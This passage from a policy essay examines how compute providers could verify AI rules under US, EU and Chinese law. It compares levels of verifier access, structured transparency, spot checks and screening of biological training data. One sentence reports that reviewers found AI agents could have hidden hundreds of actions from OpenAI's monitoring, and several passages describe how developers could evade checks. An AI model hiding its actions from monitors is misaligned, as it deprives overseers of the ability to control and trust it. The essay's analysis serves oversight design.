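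If customers hold their own encryption keys, a provider ordered to read their data would first have to write software to get around the encryption. In 2016, Apple faced a similar order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by a gunman. Apple objected, partly on free-speech grounds, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled whether Apple had to comply.

Lu argues that ordering a provider to write a tool that defeats its own security software would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as expression, including published encryption programs. A provider's security software reflects its public commitment to confidentiality, so the order would force the provider to contradict itself. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly designed rule. A backdoor into every customer's data would fail that test because very few customers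 are training dangerous models, and those with something to hide could add their own encryption or split up the work.

Critics such as the legal scholars Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt reply that code which only performs a function isn't speech. Lu answers that code can be functional and expressive at once. Her reliance on the provider's public promises is less convincing. If a promise to customers created a constitutional right, a food company could avoid inspections by advertising that no inspector would enter its kitchens. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps, although it does not make them decrypt messages they have no key for. A court might well uphold a narrow duty covering a few very large customers. Such a duty could still be a bad idea, because a thief could use the same access. Where the keys are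 inside protected chips, the provider may be unable to comply.

The table applies Lu's reasoning to the checks proposed for compute providers. She does not discuss power readings separately, so that row extends her argument.

| Check | Likely result on Lu's account | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Allowed | Owners' personal details go beyond ordinary billing |
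| Chips, hours and amount of compute | Allowed | New measuring equipment could be a heavy burden |
| Type of work inferred from power and traffic | Probably allowed, if the provider already takes the readings | The inference may be wrong, or reveal too much |
| Opinion on whether a model is dangerous | Open to a First Amendment challenge | A precise legal definition might help |
| Opening encrypted code or data | Needs a warrant or real consent | An explicit contract term might count as consent |
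| Building a decryption tool | Probably unconstitutional | A court might see only functional code |
| Limited proof of compliance that hides everything else | Easier to defend | The methods are not ready for frontier training |

Lu acknowledges that this leaves regulators with the information that is easiest to measure, which may not be the most useful for judging danger. A provider could lawfully report that a run passed 10^26 operations, but regulators would need the developer's cooperation or a warrant to learn what data went into it.

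### Personal data and company data in Europe

The Fourth Amendment gives many foreign customers little protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A German developer that rents chips in Frankfurt has to rely mainly on European law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not data about companies as such. It therefore applies to the passport number of a German company's director, but not to the number of chips the company uses. A log of chip use can still contain personal data, for example if it shows which engineer started a job. A provider can reduce the amount of personal data it analyses by removing names from the log first.

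Anyone who collects personal data under the GDPR must have a specific purpose and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. If a provider collects directors' home addresses for an identity check, it can't pass them to its sales team. An EU law requiring such checks on compute customers would give providers a legal basis for collecting the data, but an American law would not, because the GDPR's provision for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law.

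An American server maker following the November 2026 export rule might ask a data center in Frankfurt who owns its customers. The data center would need a legal basis other than that rule to share the owners' personal details, and would have to weigh its own interest against theirs. It could often avoid the problem by confirming that it has checked every customer and found no restricted parent company, without naming individuals.

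The law restricts access to content more tightly. When a customer stores personal data on rented machines, the provider usually acts on the customer's behalf and may use the data only as the customer instructs, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A provider that searched users' messages for signs of a violation on its own initiative would break both that rule and its contract.

Companies get less protection than individuals because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right of individuals. Trade-secret law and contracts protect a company's secrets, which are mainly an economic interest, but trade-secret law allows disclosures to authorities when the law requires them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already request access to a developer's model, including source code, but must keep trade secrets confidential.

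Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. A record of chip hours that the Commission could obtain fairly easily might therefore be much harder for an American agency to get.

### When two governments give opposite orders

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control when they receive a valid order, even if they store it in Europe or elsewhere abroad. Congress passed it during a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. These orders come from criminal investigations, and prosecutors generally need a warrant for content, so the Act doesn't entitle an AI safety regulator to regular reports.

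Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not enough to justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it or the transfer has another legal basis. An American provider in Frankfurt that received a US warrant for messages people had sent to a German developer's model could face a penalty in the US for refusing, or an EU fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for complying. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for challenging such orders, but only when the other country has an agreement with the US, as the UK and Australia do.

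The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for routine transfers of personal data to the US, "Safe Harbour" in 2015 and its successor, "Privacy Shield", in 2020. In the second case it found that American surveillance went further than necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023 with new limits on surveillance and a new review body. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed to the Court of Justice.

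The framework matters for identity checks because an American provider may want to keep its European customers' ownership files in the US. An oversight scheme that gave officials regular access to those files would expose the framework to another legal challenge. Chip counts would raise fewer legal problems as long as they didn't identify anyone.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Chinese officials have denied that it obliges companies to spy abroad, but a foreign customer of a Chinese cloud firm has little way to check. Another Chinese law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This could obstruct the US rule that makes companies in China screen remote users of certain American chips, because an operator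 might do the checks properly and still be unable to show the records to American investigators.

Foreign customers could reasonably fear that a safety scheme would help an intelligence agency. Even if the regulator acts in good faith, another agency may be able to demand the records a provider has compiled. Usage data alone could reveal that a foreign defence ministry had begun a large training run. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to governments, and say that an international scheme will last only if it addresses other governments' concerns.

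### Reporting to the customer's own government

A provider could report a suspected violation to the authorities in the customer's country. For example, if an American provider found that a Dutch developer had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations after declaring half as many, it would notify a Dutch regulator. The regulator would question the developer and tell the US government only whether it had resolved the matter. The developer's confidential explanations would stay with its own government, which Dutch citizens can vote out and the developer can take to court.

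*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper abstract published by the National University of Singapore's law faculty, offers a possible legal basis for regulating compute providers. It starts from states' existing duty in international law to take reasonable care that activity under their control does not harm other states. It proposes that states meet this duty through rules for providers that are stricter where the danger is greater and the provider has more control.

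This arrangement depends on the home government wanting to act, and some governments will protect their own companies or be customers themselves. More than one country may also count as a developer's home, for example if the developer is registered in Ireland, has owners in Singapore and trains its models in Norway. The American government could still demand the provider's copy of the report, so the arrangement would need a legal promise from that government not to do so.

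HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country could facilitate American checks on companies there, though it does not enforce other countries' export controls. The two countries had already worked together in June 2025 on an on-site check at Megaspeed, a data center company that Singapore was itself investigating. But The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, US investigators gave little help with Singapore's own inquiries despite repeated requests. Governments may become less willing to share information if they get little help in return.

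### A standards body or a club

Banking regulators have a model for cooperating across borders without a shared database. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering that each country puts into its own law. Teams from other countries then assess whether those laws exist and work. FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as riskier. Because the standards are not a treaty, much of the pressure on governments comes from the consequences of being listed.

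A similar body for compute could set common rules for identity checks and for counting operations, so that records from different countries could be added up. Its assessors would examine how national regulators worked and would seldom need a customer's file. That would ease some of the worry about espionage, though assessors might still need to see sample cases to judge whether the checks worked in practice.

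The main obstacle is getting countries to care about a bad assessment. They care about FATF's because almost every country needs access to foreign banks. A compute body would have to rely on access to advanced chips, which the United States largely controls, so other members might see the body as an instrument of American policy. FATF also took years to develop its standards and assessments, and the amount of compute behind a frontier model changes much faster than that. A small group of countries that host most of the large data centers could start sooner.

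Chip access can also serve as a reward for joining. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, came close to this. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could have received advanced chips without individual permission, while most other countries would have faced national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that a company in a capped country could have applied for certification, which would have let it obtain more than six times as much computing power as the cap allowed for its whole country. In return, the company would have had to meet American compliance requirements and reconsider its dealings with embargoed countries.

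That is a large incentive, and a safety scheme could use the same method by asking members to verify frontier training instead of excluding Chinese customers. But such a scheme needs stable terms, and any company that had begun preparing for certification gained little from it. Governments deciding whether to build a costly inspection system would want some assurance that the next administration would keep the agreement. They would also want a say in the rules, which the Diffusion Rule did not give them.

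The November 2026 rule relies more on threats. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. Singapore is asking for "trusted access" for its companies, but the published rule sets no standard a country can meet to guarantee it.

### How governments have responded to the 2026 rule

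China rejected the rule at once. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to the same newspaper's *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The complaint about jurisdiction is about the US controlling what a company in Malaysia may rent to a company from China. Any American scheme that placed duties on foreign data centers would face the same complaint, even if it concerned only safety.

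Singapore and Malaysia, which host much of the affected business, have been more accommodating. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with it to get around other countries' laws. Malaysia's trade minister said on 18 November that data centers should comply with the US rules on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later its second finance minister said, "We will comply", and said the government was tightening its own controls. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* adds that Malaysia has promised to tell data centers not to serve companies on the American blacklist. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports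 and power use, which would give the host government some of the records a safety scheme needs.

These governments may comply with the rule without liking it. Data centers and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in the worst case the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Both countries depend on a continued supply of American chips, so their cooperation shows how much leverage the US has and is weak evidence of whether they would join a scheme voluntarily.

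The rule also exempts US-headquartered companies from the licence that local operators in the five named countries need for new chips. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects months of delay for new projects with Chinese links but says companies renting from an American cloud firm will be less affected. Some customers may therefore move towards American providers, although critics of oversight usually predict that customers will move away from them.

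### Whether customers are leaving

Heim and colleagues argue that oversight through compute providers will succeed only if many countries adopt it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Developers can easily move their data abroad. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration," 2026), a repost of a social media article, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. Chinese companies later rented machines remotely in Southeast Asia and northern Europe.

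The new rule makes moving to another country less useful, because a Chinese developer that leaves Malaysia for Norway faces the same limit there. Its remaining choices are to hide who it is, use less compute, or switch to other chips.

Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that, according to industry insiders, Chinese companies are exploring the use of data centers in the US and Europe through local companies with no obvious ties to China. The insiders call such arrangements risky and say it will be hard to find clusters large enough to train new models. If companies took this route, identity checks would matter most, especially inside the US, where the rule does not require a licence for the rental.

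Others are turning to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The companies have not settled the amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule. Huxiu reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia, but cites no source.

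Chinese suppliers cannot quickly replace the overseas compute these companies may lose. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could have supplied about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. AsiaOne reports that China's chip production cannot keep up with demand. Moonshot has warned that without overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

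These reports cover only the first two weeks after the rule took effect, and they describe customers the US is trying to exclude. They are therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a safety scheme that let them keep their chips if they accepted the checks. A developer has much less reason to leave over an identity check and a review of its usage data than over the loss of its data center.

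The longer-term risk comes from developers that no longer need American chips. The Hindustan Times article cites people familiar with the matter who say that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If that works at full scale, the US will not be able to use its chip controls to make DeepSeek's compute providers check anything, and any oversight of them will need China's agreement.

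## Deciding how much a verifier may see

Foreign governments and customers would have less reason to resist oversight if they knew exactly what a verifier could see. A legislature has to set limits on access separately for each rule, because proving that a developer used too much compute takes different evidence from proving that it trained on a forbidden dataset. A sensible default is the least access that lets the verifier detect a violation.

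### Five levels of access

The levels in this table range from facts about the customer's company to the contents of its files. They largely follow the data categories that Heim and colleagues compiled from providers' privacy policies and conversations with providers, but the table adds a separate level for attested claims.

| Level | What the verifier sees | Violations it can reveal | Secrets it exposes | Who would newly see them |
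|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing | Owners, payments, chips and hours | Service to a banned company, or an order too large for the declared purpose | Owners' personal details, and the customer's scale and spending | The regulator, and other providers if they pool records |
| Cluster data | Power draw and traffic between machines | A large training run declared as something else | When runs start and end, and how demand varies | The provider's analysts, then the regulator |
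| Chip-level counters | Instructions executed and memory traffic | A false count of operations | Engineering efficiency and hints about the model's design | The provider, if the customer's setup allows it |
| Attested claims | A signed answer to an agreed question | A skipped test, a swapped model or a banned dataset | Little beyond the answer, if the program is sound | Whoever receives the statement |
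| Code and data | The files themselves | Most violations that leave a trace in the files | Model weights, training data and users' messages | The inspector, and anyone who steals from the inspector |

A deeper level of access doesn't include everything in the levels above it. An inspector who reads all of a developer's code may still not know who owns the developer. A signed statement that a model passed its test can also reveal less than power readings taken over a week, even though it is two levels deeper.

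How much harm a record can do depends on who sees it. A provider's billing department has to know that a customer rented 60,000 chips in March, but the provider's AI lab could use that date to guess when a rival will release its next model. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already share customer data with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, and with outside vendors for marketing. A safety scheme would add to these disclosures, and the law could tighten the rules on both.

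Customers' code and data are becoming harder to inspect. Lu notes that Amazon has automatically encrypted new files in its main cloud storage service since January 2023, and that customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the encryption keys themselves. When they do, a rule that depends on reading code or data works only with the customer's help.

### How far "non-confidential" data goes

Heim and colleagues claim that non-confidential information, most of which providers already have, can show what type of work a customer is running and how much compute it has used. By "non-confidential" they mean that nobody has to look at code or content, though the customer may still regard its chip counts as a trade secret.

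The claim holds up well for the amount of compute, because bills give a firm upper limit and measurements can tighten it. It also holds for the type of work when a customer trains or serves a large model in the ordinary way, although reinforcement learning and deliberate disguises weaken the claim.

Usage data isn't enough for all the checks the paper proposes. For example, a provider can't tell from it whether a developer followed guidelines on training data. The paper also suggests verifying that a deployed system has an adequate licence. A provider can ask for a copy of the licence without seeing anything else, but the copy doesn't prove that the licensed model is the one running on the chips.

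The gap would widen if regulators adopted the paper's ideas for more precise risk thresholds. These would depend on factors such as a model's architecture and training data, the scale at which it serves users, its internet access, whether it uses people's voices or images, and whether it can act with little supervision. Billing records give a rough idea of scale, and network records can show an internet connection. The other factors concern the software and its data.

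A few words in a rule's definitions can also require deeper access. Lu argues that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal extended beyond compute usage to a model's inputs and training data because it included questions about the model's capabilities.

Misuse is the hardest violation to detect from outside. A model that writes malicious software for a criminal uses about as much power as one that writes a harmless program of the same length. One criminal's requests are also a tiny share of the traffic on a service with millions of users, so even a perfect measurement of the cluster would not reveal them.

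The conflict with confidentiality grows as the provider takes on a larger role. A provider that only keeps records or checks the size of a workload can rely on billing data. A provider that must stop a model that is unlicensed or causing harm has to know which model is running and often what it is doing.

### What usage data gives away

Heim and colleagues warn in a footnote that collecting and analysing some chip-level data could expose details of the customer's data. Household electricity meters pose a similar risk. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) points out that utilities collect detailed smart-meter readings to manage energy use, but the readings can also show when people are at home and even which television channel they are watching.

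A rival with a developer's cluster data could use the start and end times of a large training run to help predict a release date. Interruptions would show how often the developer's machines fail, and the size of the groups of chips that exchange the most data could suggest how the developer has divided up its model, which is a clue to the model's size. Once the model is in service, the daily rise and fall in traffic would show roughly where its users live and whether their number is growing.

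Network records can threaten individuals' privacy too. Some chatbots send each piece of an answer as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each packet can reveal the length of each piece, and an observer with a long enough sequence of lengths may be able to guess the subject. A provider that kept detailed traffic records to detect training would hold clues to private conversations.

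How much information leaks depends largely on how detailed the records are. One power reading per second from each of 60,000 chips for 90 days comes to about 470 billion readings. The provider needs only a few totals from these to estimate compute. A classifier needs finer detail, because the cycle that identifies training lasts about a second, but the provider could run the classifier as the readings arrive, store the result and discard the rest. But then nobody could later re-examine the readings with a better classifier, and a wrongly flagged customer couldn't use them to clear itself.

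Combining customers' figures doesn't always hide how much computing each one uses. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could use aggregated, anonymised statistics to follow trends in AI development. Suppose a government publishes that customers in its country rented 400,000 chips, and two developers rented nearly all of them. Each developer can subtract its own chips from the total to find out roughly how many the other rented.

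The usual protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a statistic so that it reveals very little about any one contributor. Trask and colleagues recommend it for studies of large groups, such as public health research. It works less well here because there are so few large customers. Enough noise to hide a company renting half the chips would make the total nearly useless. A government that wants accurate national figures must either keep them to itself or accept that they reveal information about its largest developers.

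### The argument over deeper access

Supporters of deeper access argue that one missed violation could do far more harm than exposing a few companies' trade secrets. If a developer skipped a safety test and released the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, nobody could recall every copy. The best reply is that reading a developer's files seldom shows what its model can do. Developers learn that by testing, and a regulator can demand proof of a test without opening the files. This reply is weaker when the danger lies in the training data itself, or when the developer may have rigged the test.

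Supporters also doubt developers' own reports. Even an honest developer can be wrong about its systems. For example, outside reviewers found that AI agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Opponents can answer that a regulator needs independent information, but not complete information. Billing records can expose a false report about the size of a training run without anyone reading the code, but they can't show what the model was trained on. To check that, the regulator needs either the data or an attestation that the developer arranged before training.

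Opponents of deeper access worry about theft, because every extra copy of a model's weights adds to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding a copy has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year. If only the developer and its provider have copies, the chance of at least one theft is about 4%. If a regulator, an inspector and a second agency also have copies, it is almost 10%. Supporters can reply that inspectors could avoid the need for extra copies by working on the developer's machines and taking away only their findings, though thieves could still bribe or threaten the inspectors.

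Information collected for safety could also serve other purposes. A tax office, for example, might want to know how much a company spends on chips. Trask and colleagues attribute this to what they call the copy problem. Once someone has received information, no technical barrier stops them from using it for something else. The best answer is a law that forbids other uses and punishes officials who break it, but a later government could repeal that law while it still held the records.

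Governments already have strong powers to demand data. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A safety scheme needn't add to those powers, which courts would still supervise, but it would create new records that officials could demand. Supporters of oversight can limit those records by covering only the largest developers and letting providers keep no more data than is needed to enforce each rule.

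Fear of government access could also drive customers away from providers in countries with oversight. Supporters can reply that few other providers have enough chips for a frontier model. Customers might even prefer a provider that can prove it cannot read their files. Strict access rules could also favour large providers. Heim and colleagues warn that regulation could raise barriers to entry and concentrate power among the biggest cloud companies. Some of these companies have AI labs, so strict rules could push more developers to rent from a competitor. The paper suggests that agencies such as NIST could help with standards and open-source tools, which would make compliance cheaper for small providers.

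A scheme can let officials inspect a customer's files in rare cases without giving them routine access to everyone's. Inspection is easiest to justify when there is specific evidence that a customer broke a rule that usage data can't check. The risk that files will be stolen or later used for other purposes is greatest when officials have routine access to every customer's files.

### Structured transparency

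Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that settle in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. Another is the secret ballot, which makes an election's result public while hiding how each person voted.

Someone who shows a driver's licence to enter a bar needs to prove only their age, but also reveals everything else on the card. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. A developer would face the same problem if it opened its training logs to prove that a run stayed under a threshold, because the logs would also reveal the names of its datasets and which experiments failed.

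The framework has five components. To illustrate them with a single check, suppose a developer has to prove that a training run used no more compute than declared.

- **Input privacy** means that a program adds up the logs and nobody reads them.
- **Output privacy** means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the secrets. A yes-or-no answer seems safe, but an inspector who could keep asking whether the total was above some number could halve the range of possible totals each time. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The rules therefore have to fix the question and limit how often the inspector may ask it.
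- **Input verification** means that the logs are genuine, for example because the provider's meters signed each reading.
- **Output verification** means that the agreed program really produced the answer, which attestation can show.
- **Flow governance** covers who may change the arrangement. A regulator that could replace the program on its own could install one that copied the logs.

For flow governance, Trask and colleagues mention safe-deposit boxes that open only with several keys. In this example, the regulator and the developer might each hold a key, and a court could settle disputes. Without shared control like this, the other four protections last only until someone changes the program.

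A trusted overseer could misuse what it learns, so someone has to oversee the overseer. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem and argue that the new tools can solve it, because even a small organisation can use them to audit information it can't see. That seems too optimistic for compute, because somebody still has to write the auditing program and make the protected chips, and few outsiders could find a flaw hidden in either.

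The tools also don't settle whether a rule is good. Trask and colleagues warn that anyone who talks about an ideal flow of information should ask "ideal for whom?" A government could use the same methods to make sure that no customer trained a model on banned political writing, while still protecting the confidentiality of everyone who complied.

### Limiting when a verifier looks and how long it keeps what it sees

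Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 workloads, holding an inquiry before reporting would cut the number of innocent customers reported from 49 to 5. The law would have to define reasonable grounds, and a classifier's flag shouldn't be enough if most of its flags are wrong.

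This arrangement leaves the decision with the provider, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. It also can't detect a run split among providers unless each provider shares some information before anyone suspects anything, though that information could be limited to a customer identifier and a compute total.

Random spot checks rely less on the provider's judgement. Heim and colleagues compare verification to tax audits, which examine only some returns. Suppose hiding a run saves a developer $20 million and inspectors examine one run in ten. If inspections always uncover violations, the fine must exceed $200 million for hiding a run to lose money on average. A developer that broke the rule in five runs would have a 41% chance of being caught at least once.

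Spot checks rely on the threat of a fine, which works only on a developer that can pay it and cares about money. This makes them reasonable for enforcing reporting rules but poor for preventing a catastrophe. They also expose innocent companies' confidential information by design, so routine checks should use shallow levels of access. Someone other than the provider and developer should choose which runs to inspect, and neither should know the choice in advance.

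A verifier's access can increase as evidence builds up. Every large customer might provide identity and billing data, while the provider would analyse cluster data only for customers whose usage could break a rule. If there were an unexplained mismatch, the regulator could demand an attested answer or better measurements. Opening files would require specific evidence and a judge's approval, which matters because investigators are usually more convinced of a suspicion than anyone else.

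The main weakness of this approach is delay. A developer asked for an explanation at one level has time to delete files before an inspector reaches the next. The regulator could require the developer to preserve its data as soon as the inquiry begins. To enforce this, it could collect hashes of the developer's files, so that any later alteration would be detectable. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the files' contents, but they don't prevent deletion.

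An independent inspector could take over the deeper checks, which would keep code away from competing providers and from agencies with other interests in it. The inspector would still need oversight. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies typically audit employees' access to customer data, including who had access, when, and whether it was authorised. Inspections could be logged in the same way, and a customer who could read the log afterwards would know what the inspector had opened.

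Deleting readings on a set date limits the damage from any later leak or change of government, because deleted readings can't be leaked or demanded under a new law. But investigators need records if an incident comes to light long after training, and Heim and colleagues list such investigations as a main purpose of keeping records. They mention data retention laws that make communication companies keep customer records for a set time. A safety scheme would need both a minimum and a maximum retention period.

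How long a provider keeps records could depend on how revealing they are. A provider might keep ownership documents and monthly compute totals for several years, but delete second-by-second readings within days. If investigators might need the detailed readings, the customer could store them while the provider kept only a hash. If the customer produced the readings in a later dispute, the hash would prove that they were unaltered. The law would have to treat losing the readings as a violation, because otherwise a guilty customer could discard them without penalty.

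### Three rules compared

For any rule, a regulator can choose the level of access by first identifying the fact that would make a customer's conduct unlawful. It then works through the levels, starting with identity and billing, until it reaches one where it can tell lawful from unlawful conduct. It moves past that level only if a violator could easily defeat the check there.

| Level | Report a run above 10^26 operations | Do not serve a listed company | Limit training on hazardous biological data |
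|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing | Clears customers that used too little compute | Finds the company if its ownership can be traced | May show that a customer works in biology |
| Cluster data | Helps tell one large run from other work | Adds almost nothing | Adds almost nothing |
| Chip-level counters | Improve the estimate | Add nothing | Add nothing reliable |
| Attested claims | Can show how much compute each run used | Can show that a client list has no listed names, if the list is complete | Can show that a program screened the data |
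| Code and data | Rarely needed | May reveal the real user by luck | Show the data, if the developer still has it |

To enforce a rule that large training runs be reported, a verifier needs to know how many operations were used to train one model. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed could perform about 1.5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, so reaching a threshold of 10^26 in that time would take at least 6,500 of them. A provider can use the bill alone to clear any customer that used less computing than this.

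A larger customer that has already filed a report needs little further checking beyond confirming that the amount it reported fits its bill. The provider would analyse cluster data only for large customers that hadn't reported. If the traffic clearly came from serving users or from several small runs, the inquiry would end there. If the source of the traffic remained unclear, the customer could supply an attested count for each run or explain its work to the regulator, normally without anyone having to read code.

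The legislature could reduce the access further by changing the rule to require a short notice from every customer that uses enough compute to pass 10^26 operations, whatever the compute is for. Providers could enforce this with bills alone. More companies would have to file, including some that only serve models, but a few extra forms seem acceptable if no classifier has to monitor the companies' machines.

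To refuse a listed company, a provider needs to know who benefits from the compute. Reading the customer's code would be a poor way to find out, because model weights don't identify the company that paid for them. If a front company hides the real customer, the provider needs more information about owners, payments and clients, and closer monitoring of the workload wouldn't help.

Sharing records of customer checks exposes personal data and business relationships, and it can create many copies of them. Under the November 2026 export rule, a data center that buys from four chip suppliers might have to give all four similar records. One independent inspector could instead examine the records once and sign a statement that no customer is restricted. That would reduce the copying, if BIS accepted the statement as sufficient information.

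A customer's own clients could be checked in a similar way. The US blacklist is public, so the customer could run an agreed program that compares its client list with the blacklist and reports only matches. Proving that the client list is complete is harder. An inspector could compare the list with a sample of incoming payments, which would expose some clients but not the whole list.

An exemption can make this simple rule depend on which software a customer has installed. The 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems doesn't cover systems that include AI models capable of generating new content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. If so, a retailer could lose the exemption because of a model it installed but never ran. An idle model doesn't show up in power or network readings, so a provider would need an attestation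 of the software or access to the customer's files to detect it. Lawmakers who want a rule that identity checks can enforce should be careful about adding such exemptions.

**Limiting hazardous biological data.** Suppose a law bars developers from training on certain dangerous biological sequences without approval. A verifier would need to know what the training data contains, which usage data doesn't reveal. The provider also can't narrow the search much by the size of the training run, because the runs of concern can be small. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. At 34% utilisation, 38 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days, for about $207,000 in rent at $2.50 per chip per hour.

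Many university laboratories and small companies could afford such a run. Knowing which customers work in biology narrows the search, but most of those customers are legitimate researchers, and a dangerous customer could call itself a software company. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the use of biological sequence data while protecting privacy needs further work.

Attestation is the first level that helps, because an attested training program like the one described earlier could screen the dataset against a list of banned sequences. This is much more practical for a small biological model than for a frontier one. If protection slowed training by 10–13%, as in the earlier measurements, this run would cost only about $21,000 to $27,000 more, although nobody has yet measured the slowdown across several machines.

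The regulator would have to keep the list inside the protected environment, where the developer couldn't read it, because a malicious developer could use it to learn which sequences were most dangerous. The program also couldn't rely on exact matches. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so a developer could rewrite a banned sequence without changing the protein it produces. A program that looked for similar sequences would catch more of these rewrites, but it would also flag sequences from harmless relatives of dangerous organisms, and a person would have to examine the flagged sequences.

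The developer would also have to agree to use the program. A developer that wanted to hide its data could rent 38 chips, claim to be training a small chatbot, and never attest to anything. Its bill, power readings and network traffic could all look normal.

### When no low-access check exists

With a rule like this one, lawmakers face an uncomfortable choice that better engineering can't yet remove. They could accept that the rule will miss some violations and rely on declarations, whistleblowers and heavy penalties. This protects confidentiality and would probably influence established companies, which employ many potential whistleblowers, but it would do little about a small group acting in secret.

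Making attestation compulsory for everyone who trains above 10^23 operations would close the loophole for customers who lie about their field, but a threshold this low would also cover many businesses that have nothing to do with biology. All of them would have to use approved training software, which would slow ordinary research and give the software's authors a great deal of influence. Applying the duty only to customers who declare biological work would be less burdensome, but it would mostly check honest customers.

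Opening files at random would expose too many innocent customers. If one in every 1,000 small runs used banned data, inspectors who opened the files from 10 runs would expose about ten customers and have only a 1% chance of finding a violation. Opening files after a specific tip is much easier to defend, because the tip greatly increases that chance. Lawmakers would then have to decide what kind of tip is enough, who may authorise the search, and what happens when the customer holds the only decryption key.

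Lawmakers could also regulate something easier to check. Whoever maintains a dangerous dataset could identify everyone who receives it, so compute providers wouldn't have to search their customers' files for it. But some of this data is already public, and nobody can control copies people have downloaded. A regulator could instead require tests of what a finished model can do, which is closer to the actual danger, but those tests would miss any model its developer didn't declare.

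For biological data, the most reasonable combination is probably to control the most dangerous datasets at their source, require attestation from developers approved to use them, and allow inspectors to open files when a judge accepts specific evidence. These measures would still miss a careful developer that already had the data and told nobody. A legislature should decide openly whether to accept that risk or monitor thousands of innocent customers to reduce it, because the choice is political and a compute provider shouldn't have to make it alone when it writes its terms of service.
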